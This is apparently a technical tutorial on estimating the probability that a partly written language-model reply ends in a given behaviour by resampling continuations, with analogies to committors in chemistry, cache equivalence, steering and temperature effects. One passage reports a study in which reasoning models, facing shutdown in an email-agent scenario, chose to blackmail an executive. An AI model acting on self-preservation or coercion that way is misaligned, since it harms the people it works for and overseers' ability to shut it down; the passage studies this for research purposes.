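# Resampling continuations from intermediate language model states to estimate switch probabilities

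## Switch probabilities and how resampling estimates them

Resampling from an intermediate state measures how far the ending of a text is settled while a language model is still writing it. A researcher stops generation at some point, restarts it many times from that point, and counts how the finished texts end. Suppose a user has asked which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed, and the model has written two sentences that could lead to either an explanation or a refusal. The researcher generates 16 endings from there, of which four refuse and twelve answer. The share of refusals, 4/16 or 0.25, estimates the probability that this half-written reply ends in refusal.

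When a text could end in two or more distinct behaviours, a *switch* is a change in which one it will end in. The probability in the example is a *switch probability*. Researchers can look at switch probabilities directly to see where in a text the ending becomes fixed. They can also train a small formula on them to predict the ending from the model's internal activations, without any restarts. Both uses come from molecular simulation, where chemists have long restarted simulated molecules from intermediate arrangements to see which way a reaction goes.

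### From logits to a continuation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $x_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ tokens. A sampler draws one token at random from these probabilities and appends it, repeating until the text ends. Two runs from the same prefix can therefore draw different first tokens and end quite differently. Settings such as temperature change the probabilities before the draw, so they change the switch probability too.

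To compute the logits, the model passes a long vector for each token position through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. This vector is the residual stream, and its values are activations. The activations are available when generation stops, before the model has produced any of the ending, so a formula over them can serve as a prediction.

### The switch probability as a conditional probability

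Let $s$ be the *state*: everything that fixes the distribution of what the model writes next, meaning the tokens so far, the weights, any intervention on the activations, and the sampling settings. A *continuation*, also known as a rollout, is one complete generation sampled from $s$ to its end. Let $Y = 1$ if the continuation ends in the chosen outcome, here refusal, and $Y = 0$ otherwise. The switch probability is

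$$q(s) = P(Y = 1 \mid s) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s)\, \mathbf{1}[c \text{ ends in refusal}]$$

where the sum runs over every possible continuation $c$, and $p(c \mid s)$ is the product of its token probabilities. Nobody can compute this sum for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are already about $10^{47}$ continuations of ten tokens.

Resampling is unnecessary when the answer is short and comes immediately after the prefix. *When Does a Language Model Commit* (2026) lists the wordings that count as a given answer and adds up their exact probabilities from a prefix. The sum is the probability that the answer comes next. If the model still has a page of reasoning to write before the answer, that page has too many possible versions to list, so resampling is the practical choice.

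Resampling replaces the sum with a count. Each continuation is one Bernoulli trial, a toss of a coin that lands on "refusal" with probability $q(s)$. The coin is the same every time because the state is the same, and the tosses are independent as long as each continuation uses fresh random draws. The number of refusals $k$ among $n$ continuations then follows the binomial distribution,

$$P(k \mid n, q) = \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

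and $k/n$ estimates $q$ without bias, with standard deviation $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. For $q = 0.25$ and $n = 16$ that is about 0.11. Four refusals in 16 would be an unremarkable result if the true probability were 0.15, or if it were 0.4. Proper intervals come later, with the question of how many continuations to draw.

The switch probability $q$ at a state equals the average of the switch probabilities one token later, weighted by the probability of each token. Suppose the next token in the example is "Unfortunately" with probability 0.2, after which 95% of continuations refuse, and something else with probability 0.8, after which an average of 7.5% refuse. Then $q = 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.075 = 0.25$. As a text is generated, $q$ moves up or down until it settles at 0 or 1, but its expected change at each step is zero, which makes it a martingale. This follows directly from the definition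 for left-to-right generation. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) prove it in *Commitment Before Realization* for masked diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

### Why the count is a better target than the cheaper alternatives

Labeling each stopping point with the one ending that happened to follow it would take less compute than resampling. At a state with $q = 0.25$, the label would be "complied" three times in four and "refused" once in four, and neither label would record the underlying probability. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an idea of how noisy these labels can be. Before any reasoning, the mean probability assigned to the action that the agent eventually took was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for each of four equally likely actions. Labeling those starting points with the eventual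 action would treat a roughly one-in-three event as certain. Late in the reasoning, even when the eventual action already had a probability above 0.9, the preferred action still changed at least once afterwards in 8.9% of cases.

A model fitted to single outcomes from a large number of different states can in principle recover the underlying switch probabilities, because the noise averages out. But a single outcome cannot show whether a prediction of 0.25 at one particular state is right, since both possible outcomes are compatible with it. Resampling many continuations from that state and counting how many switch can test the prediction.

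Next-token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model has already produced them, but they measure how likely each next token is rather than the outcome of the full reply. In the worked example, "Unfortunately" has a probability of 0.2 while refusal has a probability of 0.25. The gap can be much larger, since a reply that begins with "I" may continue with "can't help with that" or "can explain". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) separates the two quantities. Its method first generates one *base path*, the original text, and records the most likely alternative tokens at each position. It then samples complete texts from each alternative and extracts their outcomes. It uses the next-token probabilities only as weights when combining the outcomes into a distribution for each position. This distribution can change dramatically over the course of a text.

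Activations seem to contain more information about how a continuation will end than the next token does. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that internal states taken before the first output token predict behaviours that appear many tokens later, such as abstaining from a question or failing to follow a format. The next token alone does not reveal these behaviours. Without such a signal, there would be little point in fitting a formula over activations to outcome counts.

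### Committors and shooting

Molecular simulations compute the motion of atoms in very small steps. The events that interest chemists, such as the freezing of a liquid or the pairing of two ions, are rare on that scale. The system stays in one long-lived state, A, and then crosses quickly to another, B. The *committor* $p_B(x)$ is the probability that a trajectory started from configuration $x$ reaches B before A. Lars Onsager introduced it as the "splitting probability" in an analysis of ion pairs (Jungblut and Dellago, 2016, *Pathways to self-organization*). The standard way to estimate it is to start $m$ trajectories from $x$ with random momenta, stop each one when it reaches A or B, and divide the number that reached B by $m$. Configurations with a committor near 1/2 are the transition states.

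Early crystallization studies used this method before its terminology was settled. Mandell, McTague and Rahman restarted a simulation of a freezing liquid from intermediate configurations to find out when the crystal's growth had become irreversible. Honeycutt and Andersen later started several trajectories from each configuration and defined the critical nucleus as one from which freezing and melting were equally likely.

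*Shooting* means restarting a trajectory from a chosen configuration. Transition path sampling, a method for collecting trajectories that connect A and B, picks a point on an existing path and shoots from it forwards and backwards in time. If the two halves together still connect A to B, they can replace the old path. Ma and Dinner used shooting to generate training data for a neural network. According to Peters (2010), they collected committor estimates from all along the reaction pathway, then used a genetic algorithm to search thousands of candidate variables for the ones that best allowed the network to predict the committor.

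Existing procedures needed many trajectories for each estimate. The method in *Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization* (Peters and Trout, 2006) needed fewer trajectories in total than a single round of those procedures. Its algorithm, *aimless shooting*, draws new momenta at random for every shot. Each shot's outcome is then one realization of the committor at its starting point, like a single coin toss, and a statistical model can learn from many such outcomes at different points. *Extensions to the likelihood maximization approach for finding reaction coordinates* (Peters, Beckham and Trout, 2007) simplified the algorithm and added a score based on half-trajectories.

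*Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (2024) notes two drawbacks of aimless shooting. It gives less accurate committor values, and its points crowd around the transition state. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (2020), a study of a small peptide, dealt with both problems. It also kept the starting points of rejected trajectories, so the data covered committor values from 0 to 1, and it ran 100 short simulations from each of 2,000 points.

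*Shooting data* record a set of states and, for each state, the outcome counts of the continuations started from it. *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) describes the molecular form, in which $N$ trajectories start from each of $k$ points and the record holds how many reached A and how many reached B. For a language model, the record would hold a prefix, its activations, and outcome counts such as "4 refusals, 12 answers".

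Chemists use such records to find a *reaction coordinate*, a quantity that tells how far a reaction has gone. The most complete example is Jung, Covino and colleagues' *Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* (2021). They studied lithium and chloride ions pairing in water and trained a neural network on shooting outcomes. Its 221 inputs were the distance between the ions and 220 descriptions of the surrounding water. The network's predictions agreed quantitatively with simulations from 763 new configurations, with 500 simulations from each. They then searched over mathematical expressions to condense the network into a formula. A formula using only the distance failed when the ions were close together, but one that also used three water variables was accurate throughout.

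A *switch coordinate* is the counterpart for text: a low-dimensional function $f$ of internal activations meant to predict the switch probability,

$$q(s) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(z_1, \dots, z_d)}}$$

The inputs to $f$, $z_1, \dots, z_d$, are a few *candidate features*, which are interpretable quantities read from the activations. They can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few active units out of many. Fitting $f$ means maximizing the likelihood of the recorded counts, as the chemists do.

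### Resampling in language models and other generators

Researchers sampled continuations from language models and counted the outcomes before anyone linked the practice to committors. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, used it to measure which grammatical reading a model expects. In the fragment "The employees understood the contract", the contract can be the thing understood or the subject of a new clause, as in "The employees understood the contract would be changed". They sampled 100 completions of each prompt from GPT-2 and from an older recurrent network, classified each completion with an automatic parser, and treated the share of each reading as the parameter of a Bernoulli distribution. For fragments of this type, the models usually favoured the first reading but also produced the second. For another type, such as "Even though the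 band left the party", the less expected reading averaged 3% and 4% in the two models, and adding a disambiguating comma raised it to close to 100%. The researchers supplied the prompts, so the study measured expectations about a given text and did not follow a model through its own writing.

Several papers applied the term "committor" to generative models in 2026. In August, Zhou and colleagues used it for the probability that a partly filled-in text ends up satisfying a constraint, which they estimated with repeated continuations. In October, *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw* (Khilar, 2026) measured committors in a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from it step by step. Khilar paused 320 images at 12 noise levels each, restarted generation 12 times from every pause, and used a classifier to label the 46,080 resulting images. Whether an image would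 show a vehicle or an animal was settled earlier in generation than which animal it would show, at about twice the noise level. In November, *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn* (Hasyim, 2026) proposed, as future work, using committors to measure when diffusion models that predict molecular structures commit to the gross features of a sample.

### Where the molecular analogy holds and where it breaks

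The core of the method carries over exactly from molecular simulations to language models. In both, the present state fixes the distribution of futures, repeated runs from that state are independent trials, and the number that reach a given outcome is binomial. Language models are simpler in one respect, because their state omits only the random draws still to come. A molecular configuration omits the momenta, so the committor averages over them.

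A simulated molecule at equilibrium can return to nearly the same configuration many times, sometimes on its way from A to B and sometimes on its way back. A text never returns to an earlier state, because each state is one token longer than the last, so it has no equilibrium distribution of the kind the chemists' formulas use. One of those formulas gives the probability that a trajectory passing through $x$ is on its way between A and B as $2p_B(1-p_B)$. It assumes that a trajectory's past is statistically like its future, so that tracing the trajectory backwards from $x$ is equivalent to sampling a second independent continuation. This doesn't hold for a partly written reply, whose past is fixed. For text, $2q(1-q)$ is instead the probability that two continuations from the same state end differently, which is 0.375 in the opening example and at most 0.5.

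*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies transition path sampling to a small model trained on children's stories. The method cuts the text at a random position and regenerates only what follows, so there is no backward shot. Forward flux sampling, a molecular simulation method closer to resampling, also runs trajectories only forwards, from stored configurations. Jungblut and Dellago warn that if the first set of stored configurations is poor, the error can spread through the whole analysis without any visible sign, whereas methods with backward shots let a path relax in both directions. Resampling text carries the same risk, because if the chosen prefixes are unlike those the model normally writes, drawing more continuations makes the estimates more precise but no more representative.

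A molecular trajectory stops when it first enters A or B, and that state is its outcome, but a text must finish before it has an outcome. A reply may open with an apology and then give the full instructions, and a first-entry rule would count it as a refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that some partial texts satisfied the constraint at one step but no longer did by the end, and they counted these as failures. They also computed two committors for one partial text, one with an extra steering step kept on for the rest of generation and one with it switched off. The physical model determines a molecule's dynamics, but the sampling procedure for text is a choice, and a switch probability means little unless that choice is stated.

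### Whether the committor is the ideal coordinate

Chemists often describe the committor as the ideal reaction coordinate because it gives a trajectory's likely fate in one number. Jung and colleagues do so, as does *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*. McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016) disagree in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, because the committor depends on where the researcher draws the borders of A and B, and those borders are not part of the physics. For example, there are several defensible measures of whether a protein is folded. Each gives a slightly different committor, and the definition provides no way to choose the best one. Many systems also have more than two long-lived states. McGibbon and colleagues prefer to find the states from the coordinate rather than specify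 them in advance. They define a "natural" coordinate as the single quantity that best predicts the whole future evolution of the system, with no reference to A or B.

They give part of the reply in their own paper, where they expect the two coordinates to be nearly equivalent when both states are long-lived and known beforehand, though they have no proof. They also grant that methods using this knowledge need much less sampling. Jung and colleagues handle additional states by replacing the binomial distribution with a multinomial one.

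The objection is much weaker for text, because the researcher usually wants to know about a particular pair of behaviours, such as refusing and complying, and a coordinate that ignored the distinction between them would not help. The proposed alternative also can't be used in its original form, since it assumes reversible dynamics with an equilibrium distribution. But the concern about borders still applies. If one rule counts a partial answer with a warning as a refusal and another counts it as compliance, the two rules define different switch probabilities for the same state, and more sampling won't resolve the difference.

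Jungblut and Dellago raise a separate difficulty. They accept that the committor is "in a sense" ideal, but regard it as a starting point, because a value of 0.5 marks a transition state without describing what happens in it. In crystallization, researchers had to compare configurations with different committor values to learn that the size, shape and structure of the nucleus all matter. Likewise, a switch probability of 0.25 is the chance of a refusal, but it doesn't explain what in the model produces that chance. The switch coordinate is meant to explain this.

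## Choosing what counts as the state

Before counting outcomes, a researcher has to decide what every continuation restarts from. This state has to include the visible text and anything else that affects what the model writes next. The table compares four possible starting points, with the same weights and sampling settings in every row.

| State | Fixed in every continuation | Drawn or computed afresh | What the count estimates |
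|---|---|---|---|
| Text prefix | The tokens up to the cut | Activations recomputed from those tokens; all later tokens drawn | The original model's switch probability |
| Saved key-value cache | The same tokens and their stored keys and values | All later tokens | The original model's switch probability |
| Prefix with a patched or steered activation | The tokens, the intervention and how long it lasts | All later tokens, under the intervention | The altered model's switch probability |
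| Reasoning moved into a different prompt | The new prompt and the copied reasoning | Activations of the copied words; all later tokens | The original model's switch probability after text it might not have written there |

### Text prefixes and saved caches

A text prefix is the simplest state. The researcher stores every token up to the point where resampling starts, including the system prompt and the user's message, and feeds them to the model again. The model recomputes its activations and samples a new continuation.

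A key-value cache lets the model skip that recomputation. In each layer, every token position produces two vectors, a key and a value. A later position compares its own query vector with the keys to determine how much weight each value gets, then adds up the weighted values. In an ordinary transformer, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same however the text continues. The model can store them and process only the newest token at each step.

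Restarting from the tokens or from the unaltered cache therefore gives the same distribution. The cache after $t$ tokens, $C_t$, is a deterministic function of the tokens and the weights, so it adds no information for someone who already has both:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x_{1:t}, C_t) = P(Y=1 \mid x_{1:t})$$

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. Always choosing the most likely token, each model wrote the same 30 tokens with the cache as it did when it reprocessed the whole text at every step. They also rebuilt the cached keys and values exactly from the residual stream, except for the keys in layers where each token attends only to a sliding window of recent text, because those keys also depend on the position within the window.

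In practice, the two routes add up the same numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their logits differ slightly. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that cached and uncached runs on maths problems always produced different texts in 16-bit arithmetic, while 32-bit arithmetic removed the differences. Qasim and colleagues may have seen no differences because their texts were so short. Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, compared saved caches with caches recomputed from the same tokens on 200 science questions. In 16-bit arithmetic, 166 continuations and 49 answers differed, and the first difference appeared a median of 88 tokens after the restart, but 93 answers were correct with the saved caches and 95 with the recomputed ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, no continuations or answers differed.

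Lorup's model always took the most likely token, so a tiny change in the logits could produce a different text when two tokens were nearly tied. A switch probability should be less sensitive, because such a change alters the sampling probabilities only slightly. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) tested mostly sampled continuations from points where the two most likely tokens had similar probabilities, and estimated how much the choice of token changed the chance of solving a maths problem. Recomputing the state changed the sign of individual estimates, or moved them to or from zero, 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the run from the cache did. But in the main set of runs the average shift was only about one percentage point, and its 95% interval included zero. Researchers can therefore estimate switch probabilities from either recomputed or cached states,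 provided they use the same method throughout.

The equivalence fails if someone has altered the cache. If a researcher steered the model's activations while it wrote the prefix, the cache contains effects of the steering that the tokens don't capture, so feeding the tokens to the unsteered model produces a different state. Matteson also warns that software with automatic caching may reuse an old cache without notice when the researcher believes the software is recomputing the state. After a steered run, this could carry the steering into a comparison run that was meant to be unsteered.

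### Why a single activation is not enough

Two half-written replies might both end in "I can help with that", one responding to a request for a cleaning schedule and the other to the question about poisonous gas. At the last word, some layer may have nearly the same activation in both. The layers above it still use keys and values from the earlier tokens, which differ because the questions differ. So the first reply could have a switch probability close to 0 and the second a probability of 0.25.

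The residual stream at a given layer determines the next token's distribution only if it includes the vectors at all positions. Qasim and colleagues showed this with two prompts, one asking for the capital of Australia and the other for the language spoken in France. They replaced the second prompt's vectors at a single layer with those of the first. The model answered "Canberra", and its output distribution matched the first prompt's exactly, whichever layer they chose.

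Generating a whole continuation also requires the keys and values from the layers below the chosen one, because those layers read them from earlier positions when they process each sampled token. The complete internal state is therefore the cache at every layer. The model can recompute this cache from the tokens alone if nobody has intervened.

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much information a single vector carries about later tokens. They copied a vector from one text into the last position of an unrelated prompt in GPT-J-6B, an open model, and checked whether the model then predicted the original text's later tokens. With a prompt trained for the purpose, accuracy peaked at about 48%, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. One vector thus contains a good deal of the information about what follows, but much of that information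 is elsewhere.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last token, and billions of comparisons across six models found no matches. In principle, that vector therefore identifies the whole prefix, and with it the switch probability. But a formula that used this fact would have to decode the entire text from tiny differences between vectors. A switch coordinate uses only a few features, and many prefixes can have nearly the same values for them.

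A coordinate computed from the chosen features $z$ predicts the switch probability with the least squared error when it equals the average switch probability of the states that share those features, $E[q(s) \mid z]$. The committor is a similar average over momenta, but physics determines the distribution of the momenta, whereas the average for text depends on which prefixes the researcher collected.

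### Patched and steered states

Altering an activation tests whether it affects the outcome. *Patching* replaces it with an activation from another run, and *steering* adds a vector to it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ is the strength. The tokens before the cut stay the same, but the count now estimates the altered model's switch probability, $q_{\text{alt}}(s)$. The effect of the intervention is $q_{\text{alt}}(s) - q(s)$, so the researcher also needs continuations from the unaltered state.

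The duration of the intervention is part of the state. A researcher can intervene once, at the last token of the prefix, or at every later token too. A single intervention changes that position's keys and values in the layers above, which later tokens can attend to, and it may also change which words the model writes. Repeating the intervention adds the vector again at each step. The same prefix, vector and strength can have two different switch probabilities depending on how long the intervention lasts, much like the two committors that Zhou and colleagues computed with steering on and off.

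Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared these steering durations on four models and five tasks. Steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and reduced accuracy less. In one example, it led the model to open with "Sorry" and then refuse without further steering. Brief steering could also change the format of a final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

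Zhu and Zhu leave open whether such effects persist through the altered internal state or through the words already written. To help separate the two, a researcher could stop the steered reply after a few tokens, then resample its continuation many times from the altered cache and many times from the same tokens in the unaltered model. If both sets refused equally often, the words alone would be enough to sustain the effect.

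A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing which token positions were steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the lowest strength at which most outputs became corrupted or incoherent. For a Gemma model, it was 50 when steering only the last prompt token, but 3 when steering every token of the prompt and reply. For a LLaMA model, the figures were 80 and 3.

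An edit to a saved cache comes too late to affect the next token, because the model has already computed that token's logits by the time the last prompt token's keys and values are in the cache. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. The comparison run without the edit should include the same extra token.

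### Is a text harder to steer once the answer is settled?

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined steering with resampling. They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct and four problems on which its most common answer appeared in only 4 to 6 of 10 attempts. For each target answer, they collected 500 texts that ended in it and 500 that did not, then subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's to get a steering vector. At every token position in the base path, they sampled 10 continuations, adding the vector at that position and at every later token. They defined steering success as the target answer's share of those continuations minus its probability without steering. They also trained probes to predict outcome probabilities from activations, which is relevant to fitting a coordinate.

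One problem asked for the profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but at token 114 the model wrote "loss". The probability of the correct answer dropped sharply there, and steering towards it almost stopped working. Across the positions in this text, steering success and the answer's unsteered probability correlated at 0.57 on logarithmic scales, and the average correlation over the four texts was 0.64.

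Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain. Their evidence comes from only four texts, and neighbouring positions within a text are far from independent because they share almost all their tokens. Each steered share is also estimated from just 10 continuations, which gives it a standard deviation of up to 0.16.

The probability scale alone could produce much of the pattern. Suppose that steering always adds 2 to the log-odds of the target answer, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. A probability of 0.30 would rise to 0.76, but a probability of 0.01 would rise only to 0.07. Steering success would then be 0.46 in the first case and 0.06 in the second, even though the vector was equally powerful in both. Comparing changes in log-odds would show whether steering loses influence as the answer becomes settled.

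### Inserted sentences and transplanted reasoning

A researcher can also change the text and leave the activations alone, but the new text may be something the model would never have written at that point. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before replying.

Their main scenario puts the model in charge of a company's email, where it learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. Sentences that formed a plan affected the outcome more than sentences about self-preservation, which had little effect. To measure these effects, they kept only continuations in which the removed idea never reappeared. The results therefore depend partly on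 what the model wrote after the cut and are not switch probabilities of a single state.

The researchers next tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from another model or from a different text by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled candidates from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. Off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero, while on-policy sentences had larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets.

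If a researcher types exactly the tokens that the model would have sampled, the state and the switch probability are the same, so a sentence's origin cannot matter in itself. The difference between resampled and handwritten sentences must come from what they say and how well they fit the text before them. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", responds directly to the plan before it, whereas the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go almost anywhere.

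The advantage of resampled sentences also depends on the task. In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences left the nearby reasoning unchanged in 11% of cases, compared with about 25% for handwritten ones. On maths problems, they left it unchanged more often than handwritten ones did, in 32% of cases compared with 9%.

Moving a chain of thought into another prompt tests how much of the original prompt's influence the written reasoning carries. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model give that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence, added each partial chain to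 the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they included more sentences, rather than jumping at a single sentence.

This experiment fixes the unhinted question and the copied sentences. The model recomputes the activations for those sentences without the hint in the prompt, so the hint can influence the answer only through the words. Copying the cache as well would have carried over internal traces of the hint. Some increase in the hinted answer was inevitable, because the researchers chose texts that end in that answer, and the last sentences may nearly state it. The gradual shape of the increase is more informative than the increase itself. Repeating the procedure with unhinted chains of thought that reached the same wrong answer would show how much of that shape is due to the hint.

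### Building and recording a state

The record of a state should include everything that could affect how the text ends. This means the token IDs of the whole context, the model version and the sampling settings. For an altered state, the record should also include the intervention's layer, position, strength and duration, and the vector or replacement activation used. Studies of a model's normal behaviour should take prefixes from text the model itself generated. Each altered or transplanted state should be compared with an unaltered one.

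Chat templates are a common source of mistakes. A template wraps each message in special tokens that mark the speaker and the end of the turn. A half-written reply must go inside the model's own turn, without the end-of-turn marker, or the model will treat it as finished. Reasoning models also use markers around the chain of thought. Macar and colleagues placed the copied sentences right after the opening marker so that the model continued reasoning. Templates also affect steering. Belitsky and colleagues note that the last prompt token depends on the template and may be just a line break after the word "assistant".

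Saving the prefix as plain text can change its tokens. The same string can often be split into tokens in several ways, and tokenizing it again may not reproduce the tokens the model generated. Cutting in the middle of a word or after a space makes this more likely. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a prefix that ends in a space may be one the model would rarely produce. Saving token IDs and cutting only between tokens avoids the problem.

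Some commercial services hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, so the visible reply is only part of the state. Two replies with identical visible words can come from different hidden reasoning and so have different switch probabilities. Restarting from the visible words alone doesn't restore the original state, because the model continues with either no reasoning or newly sampled reasoning, depending on the service.

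Other interfaces accept only complete messages, so a researcher cannot prefill part of a reply. Pasting the partial reply into a user message and requesting a continuation creates a different state, because the words are now in the user's turn. A researcher can still resample from the boundaries between turns, such as after a user's message or a tool result. A model with open weights is the practical choice for resampling from within a reply, and it also provides the activations needed to fit a switch coordinate.

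## Setting the temperature and other sampling options

A switch probability depends on both the model and the sampler. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change the prefix or its activations, but it may make a likely refusal unlikely.

### One uncertain token

A sampler with *temperature* $T$ divides every logit by $T$ before applying the softmax. This has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

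$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$, the probabilities are unchanged from those the model computed. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

Suppose only two tokens can come next in a reply. One has probability 0.05 and always leads to a refusal, and the other has probability 0.95 and always leads to an answer. Sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log-odds of refusal by $T$, so the switch probability is 0.05 at $T=1$, about 0.015 at $T=0.7$, 0.003 at $T=0.5$ and 0.19 at $T=2$.

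*Nucleus* or *top-p* sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With $p=0.9$, that set contains only the answer token, so the switch probability is exactly 0. A researcher who samples enough continuations would still find a refusal that a low temperature has made rare, but not one that top-p sampling has excluded.

The switch probability also depends on whether the sampling program applies the temperature or the top-p rule first. At $T=2$ the answer token's probability drops to 0.81, so if the program applies the temperature first, it keeps both tokens and the model refuses 19% of the time, while if it truncates first, the model never refuses. Sampling software differs in this order, so recording only "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" isn't enough to define the switch probability.

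### When temperature reverses the favoured outcome

Temperature can change which outcome is more likely, but only when there are more than two possible tokens. Suppose one token with probability 0.4 leads to outcome A, and sixty tokens with probability 0.01 each lead to outcome B. At $T=1$, B has a probability of 0.60. At $T=0.5$, the sampler squares the token probabilities, giving 0.16 for A's token and 0.0001 for each of B's, or 0.006 in total. After renormalizing, B's probability is $0.006/0.166$, about 0.04.

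The log-odds of B in this example are

$$\ln\frac{q_B}{1-q_B} = \ln 60 - \frac{\ln 40}{T}$$

The first term reflects the number of tokens that lead to B and doesn't depend on temperature. The second reflects how much more likely A's token is than any single token for B, and it grows as the temperature falls. The two outcomes are equally likely at $T \approx 0.90$, so lowering the temperature slightly below 1 can change which outcome is more likely. The same structure occurs in real text whenever a model has one stock phrase for refusing and dozens of ways to begin an answer.

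Chemists call a similar effect entropic switching, in which molecules take a different pathway at a different temperature. *Iterative variational learning of committor-consistent transition pathways using artificial neural networks* (2024) illustrates it with a simple two-channel energy landscape simulated at 100 K and 300 K.

### Effects over a long continuation

Over a continuation of several hundred tokens, the sampler has many chances to leave the most likely path. Suppose a reply involves 20 choices like the first example, and it ends differently if the sampler picks the 0.05 token at any of them. The probability of picking that token at least once is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 0.64, at $T=1$, and 0.26 at $T=0.7$. The table lists this case with the two single-token examples.

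| Sampler | One token with probability 0.05 at T=1 | At least one such token in 20 choices | Outcome B, through sixty small tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=2 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| T=1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| T=0.7 | 0.015 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| T=0.5 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Greedy (T=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T=1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

It would be natural to think of a low temperature as favouring likely texts, the way cooling favours low-energy arrangements of a molecule. That is only roughly right, because the sampler rescales the probabilities afresh at every token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probability of a whole text $x$ at temperature $T$ is

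$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(x_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}$$

True cooling would divide by the same constant for every text. Here the divisor depends on the prefixes that the text passes through.

Suppose the first token is "a" with probability 0.6, followed by one of 100 equally likely endings, or "b" with probability 0.4, followed by one certain ending. The "b" text is by far the most likely single text. Sampling at $T=0.5$ still chooses "a" 69% of the time, because the first choice depends only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts would reduce the share of "a" to 2%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) formalizes this difference, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the factor missing from temperature sampling at each token reflects the expected likelihood of the rest of the text. The molecular analogy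 is therefore weaker for temperature than for the committor itself.

Measured outcomes change with the temperature. In *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% of a set of competition maths problems at $T=1$ and 62.8% at $T=0.25$. A smaller model, Phi-3.5-mini, solved 40.0% and 47.8% at the same temperatures.

Curves for individual questions differ widely, which averages like these don't show. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the probability of a correct answer as a function of temperature, for four models on coding, maths and inferring other people's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2. Nearly all the curves had a single peak. Some started at 1 for $T=0$ and declined, while the others started at 0, rose to a maximum and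 then declined. In a common variety of the second kind, the peak was very close to $T=0$, and the model failed when it always took the most likely token but usually succeeded with a little randomness.

These are effectively switch probabilities, with the end of the prompt as the state and correctness as the outcome. Since a curve can rise and then fall as temperature increases, measurements at two temperatures don't determine its value in between.

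### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding, the limit of sampling as $T$ approaches 0, always takes the most likely token. Every continuation from a given state is therefore the same text, so the switch probability is 0 or 1 and sixteen continuations provide no more information than one.

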